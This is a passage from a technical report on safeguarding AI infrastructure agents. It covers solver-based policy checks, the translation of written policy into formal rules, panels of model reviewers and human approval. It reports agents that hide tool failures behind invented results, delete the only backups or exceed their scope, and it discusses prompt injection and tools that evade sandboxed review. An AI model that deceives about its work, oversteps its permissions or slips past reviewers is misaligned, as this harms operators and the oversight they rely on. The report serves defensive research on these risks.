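In the last row, the violation check alone would wrongly allow the deletion, because nothing can satisfy contradictory facts and the solver therefore finds no violation. A guardrail should use both checks and run an action only if the consistency formula is satisfiable and the violation formula is not. For formulas as small as those in the payment test, the extra query would take well under a millisecond on average.

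A consistency check for the firewall might test whether the statement "the firewall allows this packet, and the packet comes from inside 10.0.0.0/8" is satisfiable. It is satisfiable even when the firewall is open to everyone, because the solver can choose a packet from 10.2.0.1, so an engineer who relied on this check would approve the agent's dangerous rule. The check would work if the safety condition explicitly covered every possible packet, but the violation formula in the worked example is simpler and harder to get wrong.

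### Timeouts and "unknown" verdicts

A solver may fail to reach an answer. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), the best solver left 180 of 10,703 bit-vector problems unsolved, nearly all because it reached the 20-minute limit. Contest problems are much harder than a typical firewall question, but difficulty is hard to predict. Rungta notes that two queries that differ slightly in wording can take very different times. One extra wildcard in a proposed rule could turn a check that takes milliseconds into one that never finishes.

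When the solver returns "unknown", the guardrail has to refuse the change or send it to a person. A programmer can easily get this wrong by writing code that blocks a change only when the solver finds a violation, because that code will allow the change if the solver runs out of time. The code should instead allow a change only when the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the violation formula.

This default is safe for data but can interrupt a service. If the solver runs out of time when AWS checks whether a storage bucket is public, AWS treats the bucket as public, and its legitimate users may lose access. Amazon ran into this problem when it tried to replace one of Zelkova's solvers with a newer version. In a comparison on about 15,000 queries, the new version solved some that the old one could not. But it timed out on others that the old one had solved, so customers could have lost access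 to their data without changing anything. The developers fixed the cause, but the new version still took about twice as long on many easy queries, so Amazon kept both versions.

Solvers can also contain bugs. If a solver wrongly answers "satisfiable", a few lines of code can catch the error by substituting its example into the formula. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is harder to catch because it comes with no example, and in the violation check, "unsatisfiable" is the answer that allows a change. Some solvers can produce a proof that a smaller, independent program checks. An easier precaution for the shop's firewall would be to run two unrelated solvers and require them to agree.

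### Effects outside the formula

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system proves only that actions don't violate the rules somebody has written, so even with the corrected firewall rule, the repair could still go wrong in several ways.

The firewall formula has no variable for traffic, so it can't show whether the database will handle the load when checkout starts working again. Every waiting customer may try to pay at once, and the database may fail under the connections. The shop could partly model this by adding connection limits to the formula. If it runs at most 40 application servers and each opens at most 20 connections, the total can't exceed 800, and a solver can compare this with the database's limit. But a database can also fail well below its connection limit if queries are slow, and the formula can't predict how fast future queries will run.

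Hidden dependencies are harder to include because nobody has recorded them. For example, several databases can share one set of firewall rules, so the agent's repair to let the application servers connect to one database also lets them connect to the others. If the inventory omits one of the others, the solver will not detect that access, because it can consider every possible packet only for the resources in its model.

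Faults at the cloud provider can make the model wrong even if it was accurate when the solver ran. The control plane might report success but apply the new rule in only one of two data centres, or apply it several minutes late. The proof covers the configuration the shop requested, so only a test connection from each application server would reveal that some still can't reach the database.

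## Translating written policy into formal rules

The firewall invariant was easy to write as a formula because it concerns only addresses and a port number. Most operating rules start as sentences written for people. A solver can prove that a change obeys a formula, but not that the formula matches what the rule's author meant. Suppose the shop wants a guardrail to enforce the handbook rule "Do not disrupt customers during maintenance" when the agent restarts servers.

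### One sentence, several rules

It is unclear which services the sentence covers. Checkout clearly affects customers, but the warehouse's stock system affects them only if it is down long enough for the shop to sell out-of-stock goods. "Disrupt" could mean a failed request, a slow page or a customer who has to log in again. Nobody can measure these effects before the restart, so the guardrail needs a condition it can check in advance, such as at least four of the five checkout servers staying in service. The minimum may need to change with traffic, because four servers may be enough at night but too few during a sale.

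The formal rule also has to specify which clock to use. If the shop is in Germany and does maintenance from 2 to 4 am, the first hour of that window occurs twice on one night in October and not at all on one night in March. When it is 3 am in Berlin, it is early evening for a customer in California. The author would probably also accept some exceptions that the handbook omits because any engineer would assume them, such as an emergency security patch at noon or a restart of a service that is already down.

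Even if the shop settles all of this, "during maintenance" still has at least three readings. In these formulas, "=>" means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true":

```
Window draft:    Restart and InWindow => ServersLeft ≥ 4
Capacity draft:  Restart              => ServersLeft ≥ 4
Strict draft:    Restart              => InWindow and ServersLeft ≥ 4
```

| Situation | Window draft | Capacity draft | Strict draft |
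|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am, restart one of five servers | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 3 am, restart all five | Block | Block | Block |
| Noon, restart one of five | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Noon, restart all five | Allow | Block | Block |

The window draft is the closest to the handbook's wording and the most dangerous. An if-then formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so outside the maintenance window this draft allows everything.

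A solver can prove that the strict draft implies the capacity draft, which implies the window draft. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) uses this kind of ordering to choose among a model's translations of AWS safety rules. A rule that a guardrail enforces has to be at least as strong as its author intended. If the shop meant the capacity draft, enforcing the strict draft would cause false blocks at noon, but enforcing the window draft would let an outage through. For a promise that the shop only relies on, such as a provider's guarantee, the formula must instead be no stronger than the provider meant.

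One example is a rule that all methods (operations) of a deployed web interface must have logging enabled. A model translated it ten times, and a solver sorted the results into four groups with different meanings. The translations in the largest group required logging only if the interface had methods, so an interface with none would pass. AWS counts that case as a violation, so a majority vote would have chosen an unsafe rule.

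Acar and Goldweber's method starts with the strongest formulas and moves towards weaker ones. At each step, it asks a language model whether the extra cases that the weaker formula allows would satisfy the sentence, and it stops when the answer is no. A mistaken "no" can cause only a false block. Of 64 AWS rules, 44 had translations that all meant the same thing. On the other 20, the majority vote chose an unsafe formula five times and their method never did. When the researchers asked the same model about each formula separately, the result was unsafe five times, and in six more cases the model rejected every formula.

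Even with no failures in twenty cases, the failure rate could be as high as 14%. In a larger study of 152 statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices by hand, but they inspected only the 13 that Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged. The same model also wrote and judged the translations, so a misreading it made consistently could have gone unnoticed. Ten identical translations don't prove that the translation is right either, because the model could have made the same mistake each time.

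### From a document to approved rules

AWS sells a translation service called Automated Reasoning checks, mainly for verifying what chatbots tell people about company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how it works. The system splits a document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The system then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.

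A draft can go badly wrong if it omits one condition. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that consists only of the variable "eligibleForParentalLeave", which makes everyone eligible. If the shop's policy had "backupVerified" as a rule by itself, every backup would count as verified.

Next, a solver checks the rules for contradictions. Suppose the security team requires an immediate restart after a critical patch, and the sales team forbids restarts during a sale. If an engineer checks only whether both rules can be true together, the solver returns "satisfiable", because both hold when there is neither a patch nor a sale. It finds the conflict only if the formula also includes a critical patch during a sale. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that looks for contradictory requirements, requirements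 whose triggers can never occur, and sentences that a model translates differently on different attempts. An engineer can also use the solver to find gaps by searching for a situation that no rule covers, such as a restart of a service that is on none of the shop's lists.

An and colleagues found such a conflict in Ryanair's refund policy. An early passage denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model translated both passages as unconditional rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The solver identified the two rules, and a person could then add the exception to the first.

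Examples then test whether the rules have the intended meaning. A solver can generate situations and the verdicts the rules imply, as in the table of restarts. A manager who can't read formulas can still see that "noon, restart all five: allow" is wrong. An and colleagues' system also shows the rules in English sentences built from fixed templates, since a model's paraphrase could hide a mistake in the rules.

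AWS has automated more of this work. Its service can generate test questions and answers from the source document, according to *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). The service can also revise a policy until the policy passes its tests, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). A person who knows the policy should check the expected answers before the service makes these revisions, because a model that misread the document could write a wrong rule and a wrong test that the rule passes.

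Finally, a person approves the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from, and a saved version that nobody can alter. The review can take a long time. In An and colleagues' test, a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes a rule, a reviewer would need about 49 hours for the rules alone.

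Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that the person who must validate specifications and settle ambiguities becomes the weakest link. He is mainly concerned with programmers who accept whatever an AI tool suggests. A security team that approves 20 rules once will probably be more careful, but his objection is hard to answer when there are 1,467 rules to approve. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends starting with one well-defined section and says the most common mistake is translating a whole complex document in one pass.

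### Translating once or at every request

A company can translate its policy into formal rules once, have people review the result, and reuse it for every decision. Alternatively, a model can translate the policy and the case together for each request, but nobody has time to review those translations. When An and colleagues tested LINC, an earlier research system of this second type, it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of 1,689 attempts.

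When a model translates the rules anew at each request, small error rates add up, as they do with an agent's own changes. If a company translates the rules once and gets one wrong, that rule will also cause repeated errors, but an engineer can find it and correct it for every later request.

Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, built a system for insurance claims on this principle. Gemini 2.5 Pro translates an insurer's terms and conditions into logic once, and people can correct the result. When a claim arrives, a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers narrow questions about it, such as who is related to whom. A theorem prover then determines whether the terms cover the claim. Peer and Stabinger compared this system with Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoning step by step through the same task.

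| Type of insurance | Claims | Model alone | ATA, uncorrected rules | ATA, corrected rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 130 | 65.9% | 72.9% | 87.2% |
| Electronics | 240 | 73.1% | 74.0% | Not reported |
| Dental | 230 | 91.5% | 88.6% | Not reported |

Without corrections, the logic improved results on travel claims, made almost no difference on electronics claims and made results slightly worse on dental claims. Correcting the travel rules added 14 percentage points, and the result was well above the 76.5% that the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved alone. About a third of the gain came from restoring clauses that the translation had left out, a third from adding missing concepts and a third from defining vague concepts more precisely. Peer and Stabinger made the corrections themselves by comparing the rules with the document, without looking at the test claims. This is good evidence that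 reviewing a translation is worth the effort, though it comes from one policy, and the system still got about one claim in eight wrong.

The ATA paper describes its approach as inherently immune to prompt injection, because text in a claim can't change the rules. But it acknowledges that an attacker might alter the facts that the prover receives. An infrastructure guardrail can avoid this risk by taking its facts from the control plane. With typed proposals and a reliable inventory, only the policy itself needs translation.

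### What 99% soundness means

Amazon's system translates the policy in advance but translates each chatbot answer when it arrives. By default, three language models translate the answer separately, and a solver compares their formulas. If all three formulas mean the same thing, the solver checks whether the answer follows from the policy.

An and colleagues report more than 99% "soundness", which they define as 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions). They tested their system three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, making 1,689 decisions. Ten were wrong approvals, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Refusals count as decisions in this formula, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%.

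The system confirmed valid statements in 169 of 1,131 decisions (14.9%). Of its 179 approvals, 5.6% were wrong. AWS refers customers to a launch announcement that promises "up to 99% verification accuracy". Accuracy in this test was 42.4%, in the usual sense of the share of all verdicts that are right.

| System | Soundness | Statements wrongly approved, as a share of those not valid | Valid statements confirmed |
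|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 6.6% |

With one translation, Amazon's system did about as well as three judges that used no logic. Requiring agreement among translations raised its score above 99% but nearly halved the share of valid statements it confirmed. So the test gives little reason to think the logic alone makes approvals much more accurate. The logic's clearer advantage is that each verdict comes with the rules behind it, which people can inspect and correct.

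Nobody had reviewed the policies in this test. In the Ryanair case, several hours of human review and correction raised the share of valid statements confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none in 62 tests. These results are encouraging, but the reviewers had used some of those tests while making their corrections.

An and colleagues argue that an unconfirmed answer isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the system accepted from 9% to 46%. That process suits a chatbot better than an agent repairing the shop's checkout at night. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, compared with two seconds in the shop's example targets.

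AWS says the service only reports its findings, so the calling program has to block anything that fails. A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, the service may return "valid" for an extension given to a student with a fake doctor's note, because the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

### Compiling rules to check an agent's behaviour

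*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write specifications for judging what an agent has done. It breaks the user's request into small factual questions. Ordinary code answers the questions it can from structured records, and a language model answers the rest. The model then combines the facts into a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the solver Z3 determines the verdict.

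In one case, an agent had to summarise a PDF that its tool couldn't open. It wrote a convincing memo anyway, and a language model judging the whole record called the agent honest. FormalJudge established that the tool had failed, that the agent had given a substantive answer and that it had not mentioned the failure. Its formula classifies that combination as deception. An infrastructure agent would fit the same pattern if it reported a successful backup test after the test program crashed.

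The researchers tested the system on records from seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table shows the average results across all seven.

| Benchmark | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (harmful actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (users' constraints) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (invented results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

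Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 16.6% over the plain judge, but the gains in their main table average 17.7 percentage points. For most of the tests, the answers counted as correct came from a panel of three models, one of which was also the judge, so those scores measure agreement with other models more than correctness.

The deception test has a better basis, because the researchers deliberately broke the agents' tools in half of the cases. FormalJudge also gained most there, using the same 15 questions and five formulas for every case. This fits the evidence from ATA that a stable set of rules works better than a new translation each time. The solver itself probably contributed little, because a few lines of Python could evaluate the same formulas once the questions have yes-or-no answers. The remaining errors came mainly from the models, which split requests into the wrong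 questions or extracted the wrong facts.

### Sentences that resist translation

AWS advises customers to avoid vague language, subjective criteria and rules that depend on outside context. An and colleagues also list tables of numbers, cross-references and unstated assumptions as difficulties. The shop's handbook might contain "avoid unnecessary restarts" or "take extra care with important customers". The shop can replace "important" with a threshold, such as €10,000 of orders a month. The threshold is arbitrary for customers close to it, but it gives consistent verdicts. Where no threshold makes sense, the rule can require a person's approval.

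Some policy sentences are ambiguous. Under Ryanair's policy, for example, passengers may be able to get a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Only the airline can decide, so a better model can't resolve the ambiguity. Translating the policy into formal rules at least reveals the question before a customer or an agent relies on one answer.

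### Keeping rules current across many teams

A correct rule can become wrong when the system changes. If the shop grows from five checkout servers to 20, the capacity draft would let the agent restart 16 at once, so it should have required 80% of the servers to stay in service. If the shop launches a gift-card service and nobody adds it to the list of customer-facing services, the guardrail would let the agent restart all the gift-card servers at noon, and every proof would still succeed. It is safer to treat a service as customer-facing until its owner declares otherwise, and to give each rule a review date.

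When someone edits a rule, the shop should rerun its old examples. A solver can also search for a situation in which the old and new versions give different verdicts, much as Zelkova does for access policies. Judging one such situation is easier for a manager than comparing two versions of a formula.

AWS recommends a separate policy for each domain, such as finance or human resources, which lets the people who understand a rule maintain it. But separate policies can conflict without anyone noticing, as with the security team's patches and the sales team's ban on restarts. The shop should check each new rule against every team's existing rules. A set of 1,467 rules has about 1.1 million pairs, which a solver could check in about three hours at ten milliseconds per pair. Conflicts that involve three or more rules need a wider search.

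A solver can find a conflict but can't decide which team's rule should take priority. If the shop enforces the sales team's ban as a Cedar "forbid" rule, the ban overrides any permit, so the patch is delayed and customers' data may be exposed. The teams could agree on an exception that lets the agent restart one server at a time for a critical patch. They should write the exception as a condition in the ban itself, with a named owner and an end date. Otherwise, someone may disable the whole ban during an emergency and forget to restore it.

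The duty to install patches needs its own enforcement. A policy engine can stop a forbidden restart, but an agent that does nothing doesn't break any "forbid" rule. If the security team wants every critical patch installed within 24 hours, it needs an alarm that goes off when one is late.

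## Review by other models and by people

A change can pass every fixed rule and still be wrong for the situation. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. The agent finds a backup volume that is 95% full and has a directory called "/backups/active/". It takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and decides to delete them to free space. The command is valid and the agent's role allows it, but the directory holds the only restore points for the production database.

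The online shop's rule on deleting volumes would not apply, because the agent empties a directory and leaves the volume in place. A sample proposal in He and Yu's paper has a similar gap. It includes an invariant named "active-restores-exist", but its query only counts backup volumes, so it would still succeed after an agent had emptied them all. An engineer can write a better rule once someone notices the gap. Until then, a reviewer, either a model or a person, needs to consider what the change would do in this particular system.

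Agents often make such mistakes when their instructions are vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five combinations of agent and model 69 routine operations tasks, each worded in 32 ways. In 56% to 68% of the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the actions were safe, compared with only 9% when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". The agents were barely more cautious when the wording placed the task on a shared or production system, acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others. Two of the three models were small and cheap, so stronger models may do better.

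### A panel of model reviewers

In Semantic Quorum Assurance (SQA), several language models vote on each change before it runs. The agent submits a structured proposal and an evidence record, which is a signed log of the measurements it read, its tool output and its reasons. Each reviewer has a role, such as security auditor or backup specialist, and receives a snapshot of the parts of the system that its role covers. The reviewers have no network access and cannot change anything. Each signs a vote valid only for that proposal, that evidence and the current version of the system's state, so nobody can reuse an approval for another change. An executor checks the votes before it makes the change.

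The number of reviewers and the threshold for approval depend on a risk score, which He and Yu calculate from five inputs between 0 and 1:

```
Base = max(Blast × Privilege, γ × Irreversibility, λ × Sensitivity)
Risk = 1 − (1 − Base) × (1 − η × Uncertainty)
```

"Blast" is the share of the system that the change could affect, and the company chooses the weights γ, λ and η. Suppose it sets them to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Deleting the backup directory might have a blast value of 0.1, a privilege of 0.5, an irreversibility of 1, a sensitivity of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.4. The base is then 0.9 and the risk is 0.92. Restarting one server, with the same blast, privilege and uncertainty but zero irreversibility and sensitivity, has a risk of 0.24. Averaging the inputs would have let the deletion's small blast value partly offset the fact that nobody can undo it.

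In He and Yu's tests, two, four or seven reviewers judged each change, depending on its risk. A change passed only if the reviewers in favour had enough combined weight, based on their expertise and the reliability of their past judgements. A model's stated confidence did not count as a probability. Some roles also had a veto, so a confident backup specialist could stop the deletion even if the other six reviewers approved it. For riskier changes, SQA sets a stricter limit on how often the reviewers may have made the same mistakes before.

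He and Yu prove that, with complete mediation, no change can run without valid votes from the right reviewers, but they do not claim to prove that the votes are correct. The reviewers also have to read the agent's evidence, which can contain planted instructions.

### The test on 500 scenarios

He and Yu, who develop SQA as part of a framework called OpenKedge, tested it on 500 invented scenarios involving changes to Kubernetes, databases, permissions and networks. They generated the scenarios from templates, some based on public incidents. Of these scenarios, 310 were safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to calibrate the reviewers, then measured the results on 250 safe and 120 unsafe ones, running each five times.

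| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Static policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel with the same model in every seat | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| SQA | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, and the cost ranged from about half a cent to eight cents per change. Even the longest median delay would use very little of an error budget. SQA blocked 3.1% of safe changes, which is more than static rules blocked but much less than a single model did.

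The fall from 18.5% to 0.3% is impressive, but the comparisons give SQA an advantage. The single reviewer was the same model that had proposed the change. The same-model panel used a compact, fast model, whereas SQA could also use two leading ones, so some of its lead over that panel may come from stronger models rather than variety.

The comparison with static policy is even less fair. The static rules were given the structured request and its labels but not the evidence record. He and Yu used fixed code to label the scenarios as safe or unsafe from the system's state, the proposal and the evidence, and two authors then checked the labels. Code with the same facts could therefore have judged nearly all the scenarios correctly. The test shows that rules fail when they lack facts and that models can find the hazard in a longer record, but it does not measure how well models judge situations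 that nobody has reduced to a rule, which is the main reason to use them.

There are also few unsafe scenarios. Even a perfect record on 120 of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of unsafe changes, and a change runs only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of unsafe changes. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For reviewers who each miss a share p, with a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share that both miss is:

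```
p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)
```

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models were asked to choose the better of two chatbot answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, 6% of unsafe changes would get past both reviewers in the example. The second reviewer would catch 40% of the unsafe changes that the first one missed, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

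Adding more reviewers doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates that n models with an average correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models are worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above 2.6.

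The evidence is mixed on how much a company gains by choosing models from different providers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found about the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). None of these tasks resembles reviewing infrastructure changes, so a company would have to measure the correlation on its own cases. When He and Yu simulated the effect of correlation on SQA, unsafe approvals rose to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 8.4% when the reviewers' failures were fully correlated.

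Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they have the same information. If they all see only the name "active", models from seven families may misread it the same way. A reviewer that can look up the list of restore points is more likely to catch the mistake, whichever model it uses. In a preliminary experiment, He and Yu replaced the specialist roles with generic ones, and unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 14.8%.

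Requiring unanimous approval has a cost too. If two independent reviewers each reject 5% of safe changes, together they block almost 10%.

### One guardian model or fixed limits

*InfrastructureSentinel* (Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026), from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, uses one "guardian" model to apply a company's policy written in plain English, so a compliance officer can write a rule without learning a policy language. The system calls the model at four points: when a user's request arrives, when the agent has chosen its tools, immediately before a tool runs, and afterwards, to audit the result.

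The guardian detected more than 90% of direct prompt injections and more than 85% of those hidden in other material. A simpler filter model caught 60% and 25%, respectively. For violations that depended on context, Kumar and colleagues report only that the guardian caught "more than 50%". It mistakenly blocked fewer than 10% of legitimate requests, but the paper gives no sample sizes.

The weakest result is also the most important, because fixed rules are most likely to miss context. However, one rule in that category allowed deletions of more than one gigabyte only at weekends, which a few lines of code could enforce every time. The four checkpoints also provide less protection than four independent reviewers would, because a guardian that misreads a policy at one checkpoint will probably misread it at the next.

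Agent-Lock, presented in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. It is designed for security operations centres, where an agent might respond to an attack by disconnecting a computer or disabling an account. Fixed rules allow each action, block it or refer it to a person. They always block disruptive actions against the most critical machines, and they treat any machine missing from the inventory as critical. Each machine and account also has an "autonomy budget", which limits the number of disruptive actions in a given period. If the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in a minute, a person has to decide on the next one.

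Addington tested part of the design on 50 synthetic incidents. Without guardrails, an agent based on GPT-4 took a wrong or destructive action in 14% of harmless incidents and 22% of those designed to trick it. With Agent-Lock, both rates fell to zero. The rules blocked 6% of valid actions and added 54 milliseconds on average. The test did not include the limits on sequences of actions.

One rule requires trustworthy evidence for any drastic action, which excludes text that a website visitor can write. Eight of ten prompt injections succeeded without this rule, and none did with it. The eight successes are hard to reconcile with the 22% above, because they would be more than half of the 15 trick incidents. The principle is still useful for an infrastructure agent, because its logs contain text written by strangers.

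### Showing reviewers what a command does

A model reviewer may do better if it sees the effects of a command as well as its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace. Caper records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the workspace and tells the agent why.

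To test the idea, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report of effects, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm fell to 7.8%. When a model only predicted the effects, that share fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The median review took 3.2 seconds.

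On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. Neither test included an attacker who knew about Caper and could, for example, write a tool that does no harm when it detects that it is running in the isolated copy.

This method is harder to use for cloud changes. Caper blocks outside connections because it cannot undo anything outside its copy. A request to delete a volume goes over the network to the provider, so the report would show only that the agent tried to contact the provider. For cloud changes, reviewers need another way to see the effects, such as a saved Terraform plan or a lookup of the backups on the volume.

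### How much human approvers catch

People have traditionally reviewed the changes that rules cannot judge, and AWS made a colleague's review mandatory for production access after the Kiro incident. The review helps only if the colleague examines the change. Anthropic was already warning in 2025 that frequent requests for approval lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve out of habit.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the Claude Code agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands.

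Combining human and automatic review would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six commands that the automatic reviewer had allowed, so together they would have blocked 943, compared with 937 for the automatic reviewer alone. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers were working in a test environment where mistakes would have done little harm. An on-call engineer might be more careful with a company's live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

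Reports from live use also describe review fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviews under time pressure.

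### What to show the approver

People catch more violations when they have better information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set, often because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied raw invoice data into a file and then asked to send that file to the auditor.

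| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests they saw were unsafe. In live work, where dangerous requests are rare, people would probably be less alert.

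For the backup directory, a useful approval screen might contain the following, with invented details:

| Item | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Delete all 212 files in "/backups/active/" |
| Restriction | Every production database must have a restorable backup |
| Consequence | The orders database will have no restore points |
| Recovery | Impossible after deletion |
| Evidence | Backup records, read 40 seconds ago |
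| Unknown | Whether anyone has copied these files elsewhere |

Ordinary code should fill in these facts from the company's records, because the agent's own summary would repeat its misunderstanding of "active". If the proposal changes after the person approves it, the approval should lapse.

### When to ask a person

Asking a person about every change is slow and makes people careless. He and Yu assume, but did not measure, a median wait of 12 minutes for a human review and 45 minutes or more for the slowest 5%. Decisions in the volunteer study took about half a minute, so most of the delay in practice would come from reaching the right person.

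A company can reserve human review for changes that are irreversible, lack important information, or affect systems that many services share. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in changes to shared systems. Their agents exceeded the necessary scope in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with at most 38% on other tasks.

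Asking for approval of a whole plan instead of each step may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let the approver edit an action before accepting it. At the shop, an engineer could correct the address range in a firewall rule without waiting for the agent to try again.

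Model reviewers could reduce the number of requests that reach people. In the earlier example, a fleet proposes 1,000 changes an hour, and a company would need 50 people on duty to review them all. If 1% of the changes are unsafe and a panel with SQA's reported error rates refers only its rejections to people, they would receive about 41 requests an hour, ten of them unsafe. About two people could review that many.

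However, those people could also approve changes that the panel had correctly stopped. If they approved 24% of the unsafe ones, as the volunteers did with the best screen, about two dangerous changes would run every hour. If the panel's rejections were final, about one would run every 33 hours. Irreversible changes should therefore need a person's approval in addition to the panel's, and one tired engineer should not be able to overrule a rejection. Engineers still need some way to overrule one in an emergency, which He and Yu would restrict with strong authentication, a log and a review afterwards.

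## Executing changes with rollback and drift checks

By the time the shop's firewall repair has passed every check, the results may be out of date. While the reviewers were voting, an engineer could have fixed the firewall by hand or moved the application servers to a new group. So the executor, the program that holds the production credential, has to do more than send the approved request.

### How an approved change can fail

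A "time of check to time of use" flaw is security researchers' name for a case where a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old version. Such a flaw caused the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025. AWS's DynamoDB database service relied on automation to update its DNS records, which tell other computers where to find it. One component wrote plans for these records, and several workers applied them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one worker ran so slowly that its check was out of date, and it applied an old plan after another worker had applied a newer one. The other worker then deleted the old plan during cleanup, which emptied the DNS record. AWS says the automation failed to repair the record.

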